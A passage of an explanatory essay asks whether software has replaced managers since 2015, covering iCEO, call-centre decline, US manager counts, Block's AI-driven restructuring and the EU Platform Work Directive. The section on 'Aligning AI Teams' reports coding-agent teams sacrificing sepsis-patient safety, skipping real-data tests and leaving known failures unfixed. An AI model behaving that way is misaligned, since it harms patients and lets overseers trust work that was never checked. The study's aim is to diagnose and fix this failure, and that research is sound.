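The interviews do not show how much unpaid time such work takes on average, and some of it comes with self-employment, since independent taxi drivers also plan their own shifts. But the interviews suggest that iCEO's freelancers may have done unpaid work that IFTF's account leaves out. Fidler reported how rarely his own team intervened, but not how long the freelancers spent looking for tasks, working out unclear instructions or learning skills that an employer might have taught them.

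Peter Reinhardt raised a longer-term problem in a 2015 essay, *Replacing Middle Management with APIs*. He argued that software separates a company's engineers and executives from the contractors who carry out its instructions. An Uber driver cannot become a supervisor because Uber has no such job, and he never meets a manager who might teach or recommend him. BMann Consulting's *Replacing Middle Management with APIs* quotes Reinhardt's prediction that the engineers would eventually automate the drivers' jobs. Huff added that management and supervisory jobs made up about 10% of American employment and paid 1.7 times the average wage, so losing them would remove a common route into the middle class.

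This objection holds even if iCEO coordinates work perfectly, because it concerns what junior jobs lead to. Fidler's best answer is the training and career advice that he and Gorbis later proposed for platform workers, but those services would prepare people for better jobs without creating any. The flash organisations did offer some promotion. On the ambulance project, the leader put a particularly skilled programmer in charge of his team after about a day. This was possible because people still led teams under Foundry, though the job lasted six weeks at most.

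## How far has software replaced managers since 2015?

IFTF expected iCEO to be ready for large companies by 2016 or 2017. In September 2016, Fidler and Gorbis still called it a prototype, and IFTF does not seem to have turned it into a product. Other firms did build businesses on task routing. In 2018, TechWell named three: B12, which made websites; Gigster, which built software; and Konsus, which assigned business tasks to a pool of freelancers. Konsus later renamed itself Superside and now sells design work by subscription. Gigster turned towards larger corporate customers, and B12 now offers an AI website builder.

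Many of these firms' products need much the same steps for every customer, and recipes work best for that kind of work. The firms also kept people for some of the less predictable work. B12's software, for example, coordinated client managers as well as designers and copywriters. TechWell found a more surprising case at Klick, a 700-person digital agency with permanent staff, which had no human resources department because it relied so heavily on its own administrative software.

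Fidler's forecast that shareholders would soon compare executives with software has fared worse. NetDragon, a Chinese games company, named a program as the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022, but people still ran the group. Elsewhere, executives have mostly been the ones ordering the cuts. In July 2026 the head of Xbox, Asha Sharma, announced that she would cut the layers of management from as many as 14 to five, or three where possible. She also appointed a chief operating officer with sweeping powers, according to *XBOX Is Stripping Away Their 14 Layers Of Bureaucracy* (Parreno, 2026).

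Fidler and Gorbis also cited estimates that freelancers would make up nearly half the workforce by 2020. Upwork, which has an interest in a high figure, put the American share at 36% that year, counting anyone who had done any freelance work in the previous 12 months. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts only people whose main job is independent contracting, put it at 6.9% in 2017 and 7.4% in 2023. The estimates were too high even by the broader definition, and by the narrower one there was little movement away from ordinary employment.

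### Call centres

Huff also expected managers to lose their jobs indirectly, because supervisors would have nobody left to supervise if AI replaced most customer service staff "in a decade or so". He wrote this in 2015, so the decade has passed.

Call centres have begun to shrink, but slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment in October 2026 at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after not falling in any of the previous 62, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise with other office work. Since the launch of ChatGPT, it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump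 is an unlikely explanation.

In the Philippines, the wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may even be helping the industry. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software helps with language. An American firm might replace its call-centre staff with Filipinos who use AI, and the supervisors' jobs would move abroad with the work.

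Huff was probably right about the direction but wrong about the speed. The companies expect more cuts. Revelio Labs reports that TP, a global call-centre operator, wants to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. It also reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor, thinks AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%.

### Are there fewer managers?

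The number of people in US management occupations rose from about 6.9 million in May 2015 to about 10.5 million in May 2023, or from 5% to 7% of employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Changes in job classifications and survey methods may account for part of the rise. The count also leaves out most first-line supervisors, whose jobs task-routing software threatens most directly. Still, a rise this large is hard to reconcile with software replacing managers in large numbers over those years.

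The polling company Gallup found that American managers had an average of 12.1 people reporting to them in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. Software that tracks work could make larger teams practical, but even without it, the average would rise if companies dismissed some managers and gave their staff to the rest.

In late 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026 one organisation in five would use AI to flatten its structure, removing more than half of its middle-management jobs. *How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function* (Meyer, 2026) quotes this forecast and names Block, Cognizant, Lovable and Every as companies that have begun to work this way. Four companies are far fewer than a fifth of all organisations, though others may be doing this without announcing it.

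Companies' announcements don't reliably show why they cut staff. Sharma justified the Xbox cut by saying that its platform teams had grown by 40% since the start of the current console generation, while players and playing time had declined. Companies gave reasons like that long before AI. A company that blames AI may have the same problem but prefer an explanation that sounds better to investors. To attribute a cut to AI, one would want to know which tasks the dismissed managers did, whether software does them now, and whether the company was already planning to shrink.

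### Software that writes the recipe

iCEO needed people both to write its recipe and to carry out the tasks. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and code, can now do much of both. A user can describe a goal to one AI agent, which divides it into tasks and gives them to other agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of arrangement in *Aligning AI Teams*. A project-manager agent read a description of a programming job, examined the files, split the work into eight parts and gave each part to a separate coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another, so they were about as isolated as iCEO's freelancers. The researchers compared this team with a single agent doing the whole job, using five models from the AI company Anthropic.

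One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445.

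The teams gave up far more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent. With the two weakest models, the gap was five points or less. But the gap did not always grow with capability. In a second job, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the Mythos Preview team was only three points behind the single agent, the smallest gap of the five.

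Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage, but for much less of the gap in the news task.

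Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The project manager got better results by making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and letting that coder change any file. The most reliable remedy was to do this and also give every coder a written safety specification.

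These results bear on Fidler's argument in two ways. Dividing the work and checking the parts was not enough, because someone also had to look after the whole project. But an AI agent did this, so this part of a manager's job does not necessarily need a person. The experiment tested only Anthropic's models and used goals designed to conflict. Many office projects have no such conflict, and a team of agents might handle those well. A company would still need a person to be accountable for any missed patients.

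### Block's attempt to do without middle managers

The most ambitious attempt to put Fidler's idea into practice is at Block, the American owner of the payment services Square and Cash App. On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, announced that he would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000. He attributed the cuts to AI tools combined with "smaller and flatter teams", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dorsey’s Block to Cut Over 4,000 Jobs, Citing AI Driven Shift*.

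Dorsey set out the theory in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, written with Roelof Botha, an investor at Sequoia Capital who has long sat on Block's board. They argue that companies have layers of managers for the same reason the Roman army had layers of officers. One person can lead only about three to eight others, so a large organisation needs many layers to pass information up and orders down. Each added layer slows the flow of information. Spotify, Zappos and the games company Valve all tried to move away from this hierarchy, but Dorsey and Botha think they failed to solve the problem because they had no other way to pass information along.

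They believe AI now can. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, code, plans and discussions already exist as digital records. An AI system would use these to maintain a "world model" of the company, a constantly updated picture of what people are building, what is blocked and where the money is going. A second model would do the same for customers, using their transactions. Software would then combine Block's basic services to suit each customer. For instance, it might detect that a restaurant was heading for a seasonal cash shortage and offer it a short loan before the owner asked. If the software could not assemble what a customer needed, Block would learn what to build next.

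The plan leaves three kinds of job:

- Individual contributors build and run the systems, and get from the world model the context a manager used to give them.
- Directly responsible individuals each own a problem, such as merchants leaving Block, for perhaps 90 days, and can draw people from other teams to solve it.
- Player-coaches do technical work and also help the people around them to develop.

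Dorsey and Botha share Fidler's premise that managers mainly handle information. But while iCEO assigned workers their next task, the world model is supposed to show workers what is happening and let them decide what to do, which avoids much of the micro-management that Hofmann objected to. Dorsey and Botha also accept that people should make ethical decisions, handle new situations and judge when a mistake could destroy the company. They have given people with other job titles most of the duties that iCEO left to humans.

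Dorsey and Botha's plan is weakest at settling disagreements. Suppose two people with 90-day problems both want the same engineers. A world model can show each of them what the other is doing, but it does not settle whose problem matters more. Dorsey and Botha write that the responsible individuals handle priorities, but they don't explain who decides when two of them disagree. In most companies, a manager above both would decide. Some important information also never reaches the records, such as a private worry that a project will fail. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that software misses things like "the feeling in a room", and expect people to supply them.

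### Has it worked?

Block's business has held up since the cut. Gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about $3.2 billion, 22% higher than a year earlier. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). Spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million in the third quarter (商傳媒, *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市*, 2026).

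This is good evidence that Block could operate with far fewer people, at least for two quarters, but weaker evidence that AI replaced its managers. Gross profit was already growing by 24% in the last quarter before the cut (Fortune, 2026), so growth did not speed up afterwards. Adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some costs, rose 92% to $923 million. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits this rise almost entirely to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. Loan losses were also rising, and a lender's profits can look strong before its bad loans come due.

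Block also had reasons to shrink before its AI plan. Dorsey told staff in late 2023 that the company had grown much faster than its business, according to Fortune (2024). Block had about 13,000 employees at the time. It cut roughly 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Earlier in February 2026, people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2026) that up to 10% of the remaining staff might lose their jobs in a broader overhaul. Over-hiring could explain a good part of the February cut, but probably not all of it, because Block shrank to less than half its 2023 size while its business grew.

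Dorsey said he preferred one large cut because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. But on 4 November, Block told more employees that it was cutting their jobs. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, citing Business Insider, reports that the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and a department for learning and content. The internal message mentioned better tools for routine tasks, but not AI specifically, and Block did not disclose how many jobs it cut.

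None of these figures shows how many of the lost jobs were managers' or how often the world model is now used to settle questions that managers used to settle. Dorsey and Botha say the change is in its early stages and expect parts of it to break. Block also has a commercial interest in the change succeeding, because it now sells its internal AI tools to other companies as Builderlab. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, expects AI agents to start appearing on organisation charts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). Those charts would be more useful if they also showed who checks each agent's work and who can overrule it.

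### How quickly will office work change?

Block's plan fits the faster of two forecasts about white-collar work. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. His examples included project managers, lawyers, accountants and marketing staff. His deadline falls between February and August 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

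In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

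Some management tasks have results that are much easier to check than others. Software can easily verify that a worker delivered a file on time, but it may take years to learn whether the team should have been working on that project at all. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, AI will take over tracking and scheduling well before it takes over decisions about priorities.

The record since 2015 favours those who doubt that software will soon replace managers. Software could already assign and follow up tasks when Fidler wrote, yet the number of managers kept rising. Employment in call centres, which look easy to automate with language models, has fallen by only about 5%. Suleyman could answer that the earlier software was much less capable, so the years before 2023 are a poor guide. Block also shows that a determined chief executive can cut 40% of a workforce very quickly. But the rest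 of a reorganisation takes longer, because the remaining staff have to learn who decides what. Other companies may wait to see whether Block's staff succeed.

### What European law requires

Most of these changes have happened without rules written for software that manages people. An exception is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers digital labour platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU work through such apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

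The directive addresses a question that Fidler and Gorbis raised in 2016, whether governments should regulate the algorithms that control access to work. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can ask a person to review significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

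The directive also creates a legal presumption that workers are employees where the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work. The platform has to prove otherwise. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) describes this presumption as the directive's centrepiece. Whether assigning and checking tasks is management therefore matters in practice, because a platform whose software exercises enough control may owe its workers the rights of employees.

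Only four of the 27 EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December, and Lithuania seems to have been the fourth. The others risk fines, and until they act, most platform workers in the EU will lack the full protection. The directive's rules on algorithms do not apply to ordinary employers, so they would not cover a company that used an AI system to coordinate its own office staff, as Block plans to.
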